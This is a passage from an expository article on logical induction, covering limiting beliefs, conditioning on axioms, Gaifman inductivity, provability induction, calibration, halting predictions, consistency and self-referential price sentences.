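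M does not dominate P∞. For any factor, however large, P∞ gives some string more than that many times the probability M gives it. The difference arises when the bits record a yes or no for every sentence of arithmetic. P∞ gives positive probability to the set of all answers consistent with Peano arithmetic, but M gives this set zero. If M gave it positive probability, a program that tossed coins could print a complete and consistent set of answers with positive probability, which is known to be impossible. For the same reason, a reasoner can't get good beliefs about arithmetic just by starting with M and conditioning on one more axiom each day. The probability of the axioms so far would shrink towards zero, and the probabilities conditional on them might behave badly.

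### Adding an axiom

A logical inductor lets a reasoner add axioms in this way. In ordinary probability, the probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this formula to each day's prices and cap the result at 1, because early prices can be badly incoherent. If "A and B" cost 12 cents on day 17 and B cost 1 cent, the formula without the cap would give 1,200%.

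They prove that, even with such days, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory, in which B is an extra axiom. A classical betting argument makes this plausible. Suppose "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 40, so the probability of A given B is 30%. A trader that buys one share of "A and B" and sells 0.3 shares of B pays nothing. If B is false, both holdings are worthless. If B is true, the trader gains 70 cents when A is true and loses 30 cents when it is false. The trader has in effect bought A for 30 cents, with the purchase refunded if B is false. A trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore use bets like this to exploit the original market.

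The theorem also covers an infinite list of new axioms, as long as an efficient program can produce them. On day *n*, the reasoner conditions on the first *n* axioms. She could begin with no mathematical axioms, condition on those of Peano arithmetic one by one, and end up with a logical inductor for arithmetic.

### Certainty about "every number"

The limiting beliefs lack a property that Gaifman wanted and that Garrabrant and colleagues call Gaifman inductivity. With this property, confirming more and more instances of "every number has property *F*" would lead to certainty about the general claim.

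Non-dogmatism implies that a general claim can have a limiting price below $1 even when each of its instances has a limiting price of $1. Let *F* be the property of not encoding a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, every number has *F*, and arithmetic can prove this for each number separately, so each instance has a limiting price of $1. But the claim that every number has *F* amounts to the consistency of arithmetic, which Gödel showed a consistent arithmetic cannot prove. By non-dogmatism, the limiting price of that claim is below $1.

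Some consistent worlds make every instance of the general claim true but the claim itself false. These worlds describe number systems with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the counterexample is one of the extra elements. Logicians call such systems nonstandard. The theorems of Peano arithmetic hold in them too, so the deductive process never eliminates these worlds.

The conflict also arises for probabilities not produced by logical inductors. A proof in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows where it comes from. The proof starts with probabilities that are coherent with Peano arithmetic and adds Gaifman's condition for every sentence that begins "there exists". Under this condition, the probability that some number has *F* equals the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that at least one of the first *n* numbers has *F*.

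Suppose a program can check whether a number has *F*. If some number has *F*, arithmetic can prove it by exhibiting that number, so "some number has *F*" has probability 1. If no number has *F*, arithmetic can disprove each case, so the probability that one of the first *n* numbers has *F* is 0 for every *n*. Gaifman's condition then gives "some number has *F*" probability 0 as well. "Every number has *F*" also has probability 1 if true and 0 if false, because it is the negation of "some number lacks *F*". Repeating the argument for sentences with more layers of "for every" and "there exists" shows that every sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 if it is true of the ordinary numbers and 0 if it is false.

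The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. It follows that no program can produce estimates that converge to 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one, because a formula could describe those limits and would then pick out the true sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues ask for Gaifman inductivity only for the simplest universal claims, and report that even this limited form cannot be combined with coherence in the limit and computable approximation. They credit Sawin and Demski (2013) with proving that a very weak form of coherence is enough to cause a conflict if the beliefs must also be non-dogmatic. Hutter's distribution keeps Gaifman inductivity but cannot be approximated by any program. Logical inductors give up Gaifman inductivity instead, which seems the right choice for a theory about reasoners that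 run as programs.

### How close a program can get

Mercier and colleagues studied a problem that the philosopher Hilary Putnam posed for inductive logic, which seeks to analyse inductive reasoning by assigning probabilities to sentences. Putnam wanted the language to be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and he wanted a machine to be able to use the probabilities. Mercier and colleagues take a rich enough language to include at least the language of arithmetic, and they treat computability as the ideal for the probabilities. They find that these two aims conflict.

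Mercier and colleagues begin with the framework that Gaifman and Snir published in 1982, which adds observable properties to the language of arithmetic and interprets arithmetic only over the ordinary numbers. Every truth of arithmetic then has probability 1, so by Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities. Gaifman and Snir knew this and proposed checking definability only on simple sentences about the observable properties. Mercier and colleagues reply that this gives up the rich language. They also show that dropping Gaifman's condition from the axioms would not help, because the condition follows from the assumption that the ordinary numbers are the only ones.

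Their alternative requires probability 1 only for sentences that arithmetic can prove. When arithmetic proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their probabilities. Some probability assignments that meet these requirements are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of estimates that converges to each probability. One example comes from going through all sentences in order and accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the others get 0. No program can carry out this procedure directly, because no program can always determine that a sentence has no refutation. But a program can accept sentences provisionally and correct its choices when it finds refutations. Averaging several such assignments gives probabilities between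 0 and 1.

Mercier and colleagues also prove that no program can compute such probabilities outright. If one could, another program could go through the sentences and mark each one "true" or "false" so that all its choices together still had positive probability. This would produce a complete and consistent set of answers for arithmetic, which contradicts Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

They don't cite logical induction, but the limiting beliefs of a logical inductor for arithmetic meet their definition:

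| Probabilities | Coherent with arithmetic? | Computable? | Limit-computable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaifman and Snir's | Yes | No | No |
| Limiting beliefs of a logical inductor | Yes | No | Yes |
| A logical inductor's prices on day *n* | Not in general | Yes | Yes |

So the limiting beliefs are as close to computable as coherent beliefs about arithmetic can be. Mercier and colleagues still consider limit-computable probabilities useless for finite reasoners. They compare them with the large-sample methods that statisticians use, which also have guarantees only in the long run. But statisticians can often say how fast their estimates improve, while limit-computable probabilities come with no such guarantee at any finite stage.

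Their theorem makes this problem unavoidable for P∞. If a program could calculate the day by which each price would be within a chosen distance of its limit, it could compute the limit, which the theorem rules out. The criticism is weaker against logical induction as a whole, because many of its guarantees concern the reasoner's prices on day *n*.

### Whether the limiting beliefs satisfy the criterion

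A market that used the limiting beliefs, P∞, as its price list every day would not be a logical inductor, because a trader could exploit it. In the forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (2018), Alex Appel, who writes under the name Diffractor, showed that the same is true of any price list that never changes.

Appel's trader bets on strings of bits. The first ten bits of an unknown sequence can be any of 1,024 strings, and exactly one is right, so coherent prices for them add up to $1. At least one of these strings must therefore cost no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. The trader works through all strings of every length. Each day it sells what it holds and spends $1 on the next string. Because the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and is never down by more than $1. But when it reaches the cheap ten-bit string, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares,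 which would be worth at least $1,024 if the string were right. The possible gain grows without limit as the strings get longer.

The trader can't do this to a real logical inductor, because the price of a string may fall between the purchase and the sale. The trader's losses could then add up.

Appel concluded that the criterion seems too strong, because it restricts how prices approach their limit as well as the limit itself. He separated two demands in it. One is that no trader should profit in every plausible world, and P∞ meets this demand because it is coherent. The other is that no trader should have unlimited gains in even one plausible world, and P∞ fails this one. Each of the trader's purchases is a fair bet by P∞'s own probabilities, and the large gains occur only in worlds to which P∞ gives less and less weight. The result therefore casts more doubt on how the criterion counts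 gains than on the limiting beliefs.

The post suggests two repairs. The first counts unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The second requires the trader's net worth to grow towards infinity and stay high, whereas Appel's trader is usually down a dollar and only occasionally far ahead. A commenter argued that the second repair fails. Another trader could look for a series of sentences whose probability of all being true keeps falling as more are added, then spend half a dollar on the first, a quarter on the first two both being true, an eighth on the first three all being true, and so on. If the prices fall fast enough, each purchase buys at least one share, and in a world where all the sentences are true, the trader's wealth grows without limit and never falls back. The commenter sketched this argument without proving the continuity details.

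A reader of a later introduction to logical induction raised Appel's result as a troubling objection. The person who replied called it puzzling but far from damning, and described unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. As they remembered the theorem, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every possible deductive process also meets the original one. If that is right, the two criteria differ only over markets built for particular deductive processes. A market that opened with the final prices for arithmetic would be one of these, because its designer would have to know in advance everything the process would ever publish.

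## Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

A very simple procedure also gives probability 1 to every theorem, and to no other sentence, in the limit. It starts every sentence at probability 0, goes through all proofs in order of length, and changes a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. But this means a theorem has probability 0 until its proof is found, and after that a probability is no longer needed. Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to argue that the hard part is recognizing patterns well before the proofs are found.

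### Provability induction

Take a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... that an efficient program can write out, meaning that it produces φₙ in time polynomial in *n*. Suppose they are all theorems. Provability induction is the result that a logical inductor's price for φₙ on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows:

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1.

If the theory refutes every sentence on the list, the price approaches 0. The program only has to write the sentences, not prove them, so their proofs can be any length. Critch (2016) calls such statements "easy to write down" in the abstract of a seminar talk.

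The main example is a slow program, *prg*, that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. The theory can't prove this as a general rule, but it can prove it for each particular input, because a complete record of the run amounts to a proof. Suppose the deductive process needs until day *f*(*n*) to finish the run for input *n*. The sentence "*prg* outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*" takes almost no time to write, so provability induction applies. For large *n*, the sentence's price is close to $1 by day *n*, which is *f*(*n*) − *n* days before the process confirms it, and this lead is longer for slower programs.

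Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan often stated results without proving them, and Hardy tried to verify them. Once enough of Ramanujan's claims had held up, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one, even if he was far from being able to prove it.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the price of φₙ on day *n* were below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until that sentence was true in every plausible world, and gain at least 10 cents. Then it could do the same with the next underpriced sentence. It would never have more than 90 cents at risk and its profit would grow without limit, so it would exploit the market. The same argument works for any price below $1. The trader's program contains the rule for writing the sentences and a price level,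 but nothing about how *prg* works.

### Why the trader limits its open positions

The earlier trader that bought 1+1=2 at 50 cents could safely buy a share every day, because a single published theorem settled all its shares. Here the trader buys a share in a different sentence each day. Suppose φ₁ takes 1 day to prove, φ₂ takes 10, φ₃ takes 100, and so on. If the trader paid 90 cents per share, it would own 1,000 shares on day 1,000, but the process would have proved only four of the sentences. In a plausible world where the other 996 were false, the trader would be down $896. This possible loss grows without limit, so the trader would not count as exploiting the market, even though every share will turn out to be worth $1.

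The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share in total across all sentences that are still open. To follow this rule, it has to check which sentences the process has settled, but a full check could take longer than a polynomial-time program is allowed. So on day *n* it runs each check for only *n* steps, and it treats a sentence as open until a check shows that it is settled. It may be late to register that a share has paid off, but it never treats an open sentence as settled.

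This caution makes the trader extremely slow. With the proof times above, it would buy its third share on day 10 and hold it for about a billion days, or nearly three million years. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose traders that make the proofs easy, and that a cleverer one could exploit the same error faster. The slow trader is enough to prove the theorem because the criterion has no deadline.

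### What "timely" means

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns probabilities *p*ₙ to the sentences φₙ "in a timely manner" if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a day *N* such that

|Pₙ(φₙ) − *p*ₙ| < ε for all *n* > *N*.

Efficient programs must be able to write out both the sentences and the probabilities. In provability induction, every *p*ₙ is 1. The definition puts no limit on *N*, so the prices may be badly wrong for an extremely long time before they become accurate. No program can calculate in general how long a theorem's price will take to rise.

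In the spreadsheet of prices, this definition looks only at the diagonal, which holds the price of sentence *n* on day *n*. The choice of diagonal is fairly arbitrary. If an efficient program can write out the whole list, other efficient programs can write out only the even-numbered or only the odd-numbered sentences. Provability induction applies to both shorter lists, so the day-*n* prices of sentences 2*n* − 1 and 2*n* must also approach $1. The same reasoning works for sentence *n*² on day *n*, or for any other polynomial in *n*. The sentence number can grow even faster if the sentences stay short. For example, "*prg* outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input 2ⁿ" is easy to write, so its price on day *n* also approaches $1.

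Two further theorems concern prices after day *n*. The first applies when the limiting prices of the sentences follow a pattern *p*ₙ that an efficient program can write out. For large *n*, the price of φₙ then stays close to *p*ₙ on every day from *n* onwards. The second rules out prices that keep lagging behind a rise. If every φₙ will reach at least 10 cents on day *n* or later, then for large *n* its price on day *n* must already be close to 10 cents or higher. Roughly, a trader could otherwise keep buying on day *n* and selling after the rise.

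All of these guarantees are about lists, and they imply very little about a single conjecture. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. If it is true, each sentence in the list "there is a pair of twin primes above *n*", for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, has a proof in arithmetic that exhibits a pair. The price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* therefore approaches $1 as *n* grows, and so does the price of "there is a pair of twin primes above 2ⁿ".

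The conjecture itself is a single sentence. Repeating it every day would make a list, but provability induction would then guarantee only that its price approaches $1 if it has a proof, which coherence in the limit already guarantees. If it has no proof, its limiting price is below $1, even if every sentence on the other list is true. On any particular day, a logical inductor could price it at 2 cents or 98 cents.

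Garrabrant and colleagues reply that a single claim belongs to many lists. For example, "*prg* outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to the list that varies the input and to the list that varies the output. They hope that the patterns in these lists will give the claim a reasonable probability before it is feasible to run the program. This is plausible, but they don't prove that any particular claim will have a reasonable probability by any particular day.

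### Claims that look random

Provability induction covers lists of sentences that are all true or all false. A list of claims that various digits of pi are 7s includes both true and false claims, and, as argued earlier, a reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each claim a probability of about 10%.

This applies only to digits that are far out. A trader gets polynomial time to prepare its order for day *n*, which is enough to calculate the *n*th digit of pi, so the market must eventually price claims about that digit near $0 or $1. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digit at position Ack(*n*, *n*), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a claim such as "The Ack(*n*, *n*)th digit of pi is a 7" is still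 short enough to write down.

Suppose that 10% of these claims are true and the market keeps pricing them at 8 cents. A trader that buys 100 shares, one claim at a time, pays $8 and collects about $10, so it gains 2 cents a share on average, even though it can't tell which of the digits are 7s. If the market charges 12 cents instead, a trader can make the same average gain by selling.

This trader also holds at most one open share in total, so it buys only some of the claims. Which ones it buys depends on the market's prices and on when the process settles the earlier digits. A 10% frequency across the whole list would not be enough if the claims it bought were true only 5% of the time. The theorem therefore requires the same frequency in every selection a trader could make.

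A selection gives each claim a weight *w*ᵢ from 0 to 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. With weights of only 0 and 1, it simply picks out infinitely many of the claims. An efficient program writes the formulas for the weights, using the same continuous operations as a trader's orders, so the weights can depend on past and current prices. Let *t*ᵢ be 1 if the theory proves φᵢ and 0 if it refutes it. The list is pseudorandom with frequency *p* if, for every such selection,

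(*w*₁*t*₁ + ... + *w*ₙ*t*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + ... + *w*ₙ) → *p*.

A list is pseudorandom relative to a particular market and its traders. The digits of pi are determined, but they look random to anyone who can't compute them in time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can write out the list, the theory proves or disproves every claim on it, and the list is pseudorandom with frequency *p*, then Pₙ(φₙ) → *p*. Each price later moves to $0 or $1, when the process computes the digit.

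Provability induction is a special case of this theorem. Any selection from a list of theorems contains only true sentences, so the list is pseudorandom with frequency 1.

A list produced by real coin tosses would be pseudorandom with probability 1. For the distant digits of pi, pseudorandomness is an assumption that seems very likely to be true, but nobody has proved even that a tenth of pi's digits are 7s.

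### Calibration and bias

The theorem on pseudorandom lists uses a fact about the claims to draw a conclusion about their prices. Calibration concerns the reverse inference, from prices to claims. If a logical inductor prices infinitely many claims on a list at about 80 cents, are about 80% of those claims true?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with a qualification. Their result applies to a list of claims that an efficient program can write out, all of them settled by the theory. Among the claims priced between, say, 79 and 81 cents on their day, if the proportion that are true converges, its limit is from 79% to 81%. Otherwise, the proportion keeps returning to that range, or arbitrarily close to it, but may spend long periods far away.

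The qualification is necessary because a sensible reasoner can look badly calibrated through no fault of her own. Imagine a list in which claim 1 stands alone, the next 10 claims all have the same truth value, the next 100 all have the same truth value, and so on. Whether a group is true depends on whether some distant digit of pi is even. If she can't predict these digits, she should give every claim 50%. Suppose the groups happen to alternate between true and false:

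| Claims so far | True so far | Proportion true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 111 | 101 | 91% |
| 1,111 | 101 | 9% |

The proportion keeps crossing 50% but never settles there. Her record looks terrible on most days, even though she has given the right probability every time.

Calibration is also easy to fake. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to 100 claims and only 70 are true. She can add 50 claims that she knows to be true and give them 80% as well, which makes 120 out of 150, or 80%. A better test is whether anyone can find a group of claims on which her probabilities are consistently too high or too low. A critic could pick out the 50 easy claims and show that her probability was too low for every one.

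The unbiasedness theorem applies to any selection of claims of the kind used to define pseudorandomness. The difference between the average price of the selected claims and the proportion that are true comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to zero. The calibration theorem follows by selecting claims according to their price. Neither theorem requires the reasoner to learn whether earlier claims are true before she prices the next one.

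Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, with such feedback, the difference converges to zero. The selected claims must be far enough apart that a program can work out whether each is true before the next one's day or, more exactly, in a number of steps at most proportional to that day's number. The days themselves must also be reasonably easy to compute. The full list of grouped claims fails the feedback condition, because a reasoner may have to assign probabilities to billions of claims in a group before she finds out whether any of them is true.

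A broader version of the pseudorandomness theorem covers the grouped claims. It considers only selections whose total weight between any day *n* and a later day *f*(*n*) stays below a fixed limit. This limit, which resembles the one on a trader's open positions, stops a selection from counting a billion copies of the same coin toss as a billion separate results. If the parity of the distant digits is unpredictable in this sense, the price of the *n*th grouped claim on day *n* approaches 50 cents.

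### Claims that exclude each other

The reasoner knows that *prg* always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Even if she can't tell which output to expect, her probabilities for the three claims about input *n* should add up to 100%, because exactly one of them is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of the three prices on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows. The same holds for any fixed number of lists of claims if efficient programs can write out the lists and the theory proves, for each *n*, that exactly one of the *n*th claims is true.

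Suppose the three claims cost 50, 40 and 20 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.10 and wait until every plausible world makes exactly one of them true. It then owes $1 and keeps 10 cents, whichever claim is true. If the prices instead add up to 90 cents, it can buy one share of each and gain 10 cents. If errors of this size kept occurring, the trader could exploit the market, again by limiting how many bets it had open at once.

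When claims exclude each other but might all be false, only the first half of the argument works. A trader can still profit by selling both "*prg* outputs 0" and "*prg* outputs 1" when their prices total more than $1, as in the earlier example, where each cost 60 cents. But buying both for 80 cents wouldn't guarantee a profit, because the output might be 2. The two prices must therefore add up to at most about $1 by day *n*, for large *n*. This solves the problem of the reasoner who gives 100% to both claims until the program halts, but only for lists of such claims and only from some unspecified day on.

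The general theorem covers any linear inequality between the truth values of a fixed number of claims. For example, if a program *helper* reports an error only on inputs for which *prg* outputs 0, then the price of "*prg* outputs 0 on input *n*" must be at least about as high as the price of "*helper* reports an error on input *n*". If exactly three claims in each group of seven are true, their prices must add up to about $3, even if it is very hard to tell which three are true. The coefficients can change from day to day and depend on the prices, as long as they stay bounded and an efficient program can write them out.

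These constraints keep the prices consistent with one another, but they don't make them accurate. If exactly one of three claims is true, prices of 33⅓ cents each satisfy the constraint, and so do prices of $1, 0 and 0 with the $1 on the wrong claim. Accuracy has to come from other patterns. Suppose exactly three of seven claims are true, and a pattern suggests that one of the seven is probably false. The price of that claim falls, and the combined price of the others must rise to keep the total near $3.

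### Programs that halt and programs that don't

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Logical inductors can still learn to predict halting for many lists of programs. Suppose an efficient program can write out a list of programs and their inputs. If every program on the list halts, the day-*n* price of "program *n* halts on its input" approaches $1 as *n* grows, however long the programs take to run. If the theory can prove that each program never halts, the price approaches $0.

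Both results follow directly from provability induction, since every claim in the first case is a theorem and every claim in the second is refutable. Each result would mean little without the other, because a market that priced every claim about halting at $1 would satisfy the first and fail the second.

Some programs run forever although the theory can't prove it. The price of the claim that such a program halts stays above zero in the limit, because the theory can't refute the claim. But the market does assign low prices to claims that such programs halt soon. Let *f* be any computable function, however fast it grows. If none of the programs on a list halts, the price of "program *n* halts within *f*(*n*) steps" on day *n* approaches 0 as *n* grows. The theory can refute each of these claims with a proof that traces the program through *f*(*n*) steps, so provability induction applies again.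 Garrabrant and colleagues say the market groups these programs with some that halt after an extremely long time.

These results don't contradict Turing's proof that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. In a logical inductor for arithmetic, the price of the claim that a particular program halts approaches $1 if the program halts and some number below $1 if it doesn't. But a price of 95 cents today is compatible with either outcome, and you can't calculate how long to wait before trusting the price. The theorems about lists don't solve this problem, because they apply only when every program on the list behaves in the required way, and a list of all possible programs includes some that halt and some that don't. In the abridged paper, Garrabrant and colleagues say their results support a common view among computer scientists, that one can form accurate beliefs about large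 classes of well-behaved programs even though no method works for all programs.

### Trusting that a theory is consistent

A theory is inconsistent if it proves a contradiction. One way to look for a contradiction is to check every proof up to a certain length. For a consistent theory, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of

"no proof of a contradiction from the theory has *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols"

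approaches $1 on day *n*, for any computable function *f*. This is called belief in finitistic consistency. With *f*(*n*) = Ack(*n*, *n*), the claim soon covers proofs far too long for anyone to write down, let alone check.

This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, which concerns the claim that no proof of *any* length ends in a contradiction. Only finitely many proofs have up to *f*(*n*) symbols, so arithmetic can prove that none of them ends in a contradiction by checking each one. Each bounded claim is therefore a theorem, and provability induction applies. The limiting price of the unbounded claim is still below $1.

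A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic can also learn about the consistency of ZFC, a stronger theory that can prove Peano arithmetic consistent. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor's probabilities that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with up to *f*(*n*) symbols approach 1 as *n* grows. Peano arithmetic can express these claims because a search through finitely many ZFC proofs is an ordinary computation.

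Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these results are unimpressive on their own. A procedure that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would do just as well on consistent theories, but it would also treat inconsistent theories as consistent until it found their contradictions. A logical inductor can do better. If an efficient program can list a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor's price on day *n* for "theory *n* is inconsistent" approaches $1 as *n* grows, even if the shortest contradiction in each theory is far too long for the deductive process to have reached by that day.

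## Beliefs about one's own beliefs

A reasoner who learns to trust Peano arithmetic is making predictions about a proof search that runs separately from her own thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues raise the objection that the real difficulty in Gödel's and Turing's theorems is self-reference rather than prediction. Gödel's sentence is true exactly when the axioms don't prove it, and Turing's argument uses a program that halts exactly when another program predicts that it won't. Logical inductors face the same difficulty with sentences about their own prices, such as the earlier χ, which was true exactly when its price was below 50 cents.

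### How a sentence can refer to its own price

A statement like "φ costs more than 70 cents on day 100" is about a program's output, so the theory can prove or refute it by tracing the calculation. It is less obvious that φ can be this statement itself, since no sentence has room for a complete quotation of itself. The diagonal lemma, which comes from Gödel's work, avoids the problem by using a recipe for building the sentence in place of a quotation. Take this phrase, which has a blank in it:

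"The sentence you get by filling the blank in ___ with its own quotation costs less than 80 cents on day *n*."

Filling the blank with a quotation of the whole phrase produces a statement about the price of a sentence, and that sentence is the statement itself. In arithmetic, code numbers replace quotations, and filling a blank is a routine calculation with those numbers. The theory can then prove that the sentence is true if and only if its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents.

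### Introspection

The simpler case is a sentence about the price of some other sentence. Suppose an efficient program writes out a list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... and let ψₙ be the sentence "*a*ₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < *b*ₙ", where *a*ₙ and *b*ₙ are bounds that an efficient program can also write out. For any single *n*, the reasoner may not yet have noticed that ψₙ is about her own prices. Over the whole list, she learns the connection. For any margins δₙ > 0 that shrink to zero and that an efficient program can write out, there are errors εₙ > 0, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day *n*:

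- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between *a*ₙ + δₙ and *b*ₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) > 1 − εₙ
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is at most *a*ₙ − δₙ or at least *b*ₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) < εₙ

For example, suppose the bounds are 70 and 90 cents and the margin is one cent. If φₙ costs 80 cents on some late day, ψₙ costs nearly $1, and if φₙ costs 60 cents, ψₙ costs almost nothing. If φₙ costs 70.5 cents, the theorem guarantees nothing about the price of ψₙ.

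The margins come from the continuity rule. A trader can profit by buying ψₙ when it is true but cheap. ψₙ switches from false to true as the price of φₙ crosses 70 cents, but a continuous trader's order can't jump at that point. It has to grow gradually, from nothing at 70 cents to a full share at 71. When the price of φₙ is just above 70 cents, the order is too small to force the price of ψₙ up.

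### "My price on day *n* is below 80 cents"

Let χₙ be the sentence from the diagonal lemma, which is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents. As with χ, someone who could see the price exactly would always know what to do:

| Price of χₙ on day *n* | χₙ is | Best order | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | true | buy | 30 cents |
| 79 cents | true | buy | 21 cents |
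| 80 cents | false | sell | 80 cents |
| 90 cents | false | sell | 90 cents |

A continuous trader can follow this table except when the price is very close to 80 cents. Suppose it buys a full share when the price is at least 1/*n* of a dollar below 80 cents on day *n*, a fraction of a share when the price is closer than that, and nothing at 80 cents or above. It then buys a full share at 79 cents or less on day 100, and at 79.9 cents or less on day 1,000. If the price were 79 cents or less on infinitely many days, this trader would gain at least 21 cents each time, once the deductive process had confirmed the price. By limiting its open positions as before, it would exploit the market. A similar trader that sells would exploit a market whose price kept returning to 81 cents or more.

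The same argument works for any distance from 80 cents, so the price of χₙ on day *n* approaches 80 cents as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this paradox resistance, and they prove it for every rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

"Logical Induction" compares χₙ to the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which can't consistently be either true or false. But χₙ always has a truth value. Once the reasoner has set her prices for day *n*, anyone who can calculate them precisely enough can see whether χₙ is true. She can't set a price that agrees with the answer, because a price near $1 makes the sentence false and a price near zero makes it true.

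On some days the price is slightly below 80 cents, so χₙ is true, and on others it is at or slightly above 80 cents, so χₙ is false. By the unbiasedness theorem, if the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, ..., χₙ converges, it converges to 80%, which means the price is slightly below 80 cents on about four days in five.

To make this less strange, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". Becoming confident that the claim is true gives you a reason to think it false, and vice versa. Your confidence swings back and forth until it is so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it to be below 80%.

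The same sentence shows why the introspection theorem needs margins. Let φₙ be χₙ, with bounds of 0 and 80 cents. For large *n*, ψₙ is then true exactly when χₙ is, so the price of ψₙ must also approach 80 cents. Without margins, the theorem would require that price to be close to $1 or zero every day.

### Expected values of uncertain quantities

Garrabrant and colleagues need expected values as well as probabilities to describe what a reasoner thinks about her future beliefs. They define an expected value for any formula that the theory proves to pick out exactly one number, such as "the output of this program on input 7" or "the price of φ on day 200". They consider only numbers from 0 to 1.

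The textbook way to calculate a number's expected value is to divide its range into intervals, multiply a value from each interval by the probability that the number is in it, and add up the results. With early prices, this can give an impossible answer. A reasoner who hasn't noticed that a number can't be in two intervals at once might give 90% both to "between 0.5 and 0.75" and to "between 0.75 and 1". Even using the bottom of each interval, the expected value would be 0.45 + 0.675 = 1.125, although the number can't be larger than 1.

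So they average the prices of threshold sentences. The expected value of *X* on day *n* is

Eₙ(*X*) = (1/*n*) × [Pₙ("*X* > 0") + Pₙ("*X* > 1/*n*") + ... + Pₙ("*X* > (*n*−1)/*n*")].

If the reasoner is certain that *X* is 0.6, about 60% of these sentences cost $1 and the rest cost nothing, so the average is about 0.6. On day 4, prices of 100, 80, 40 and 10 cents give an expected value of 0.575. The average always lies between 0 and 1, and it gets more precise every day. It also behaves as an expected value should. For example, if a quantity is 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, its expected value on day *n* gets closer and closer to the price of φₙ.

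### What the reasoner expects to believe later

If a detective knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet was the murderer, she should be convinced already. In ordinary probability theory, today's belief is always an average of the beliefs one might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for a reasoner whose beliefs change because she has thought for longer. Let *f*(*n*) be a day later than *n* that isn't too hard to calculate, such as 2*n* or 2ⁿ. For any list of sentences that an efficient program can write out, the difference between

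Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ("the price of φₙ on day *f*(*n*)")

shrinks to zero as *n* grows. They call this "no expected net update".

Suppose it failed, and φₙ kept costing 30 cents on day *n* while its expected later price was 50 cents. The expected later price is the average price of the threshold sentences, so a trader can sell 1/*n* of a share in each for 50 cents in total and buy a share of φₙ for 30. By day *f*(*n*), the reasoner knows her current price for φₙ, so the bundle of threshold shares costs about the same as φₙ. The trader reverses both trades at almost no net cost and keeps about 20 cents.

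This theorem alone doesn't mean she trusts herself. In the abridged paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who gives φ a probability of 50% and is sure that she will later work out the answer and then believe the opposite, giving φ 0% if it is true and 100% if it is false. Her expected later probability is 50%, the same as today's, even though she expects to end up completely wrong.

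### Self-trust

The self-trust theorem rules out this kind of reasoner. Roughly, for large *n*, a logical inductor assigns φ a probability of at least about 95% given that it will later be more than 95% sure of φ, even if it currently thinks φ is unlikely.

The exact statement replaces "more than 95% sure" with a weight that increases gradually. With a margin of one percentage point, the weight is 0 if the later price is 95 cents or less, one half at 95.5 cents, and 1 at 96 cents or more. Let *w*ₙ be this weight for the price of φₙ on day *f*(*n*), let *t*ₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and let *p* be the threshold, here 0.95. In the limit of large *n*, the theorem gives

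Eₙ(*t*ₙ × *w*ₙ) ≥ *p* × Eₙ(*w*ₙ), up to an error that shrinks to zero.

If Eₙ(*w*ₙ) isn't close to zero, dividing both sides by it gives the rough version. For the reasoner who expects to react insanely, the left side is 0, because φ is never true when her later price is high. The right side is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so she violates the inequality.

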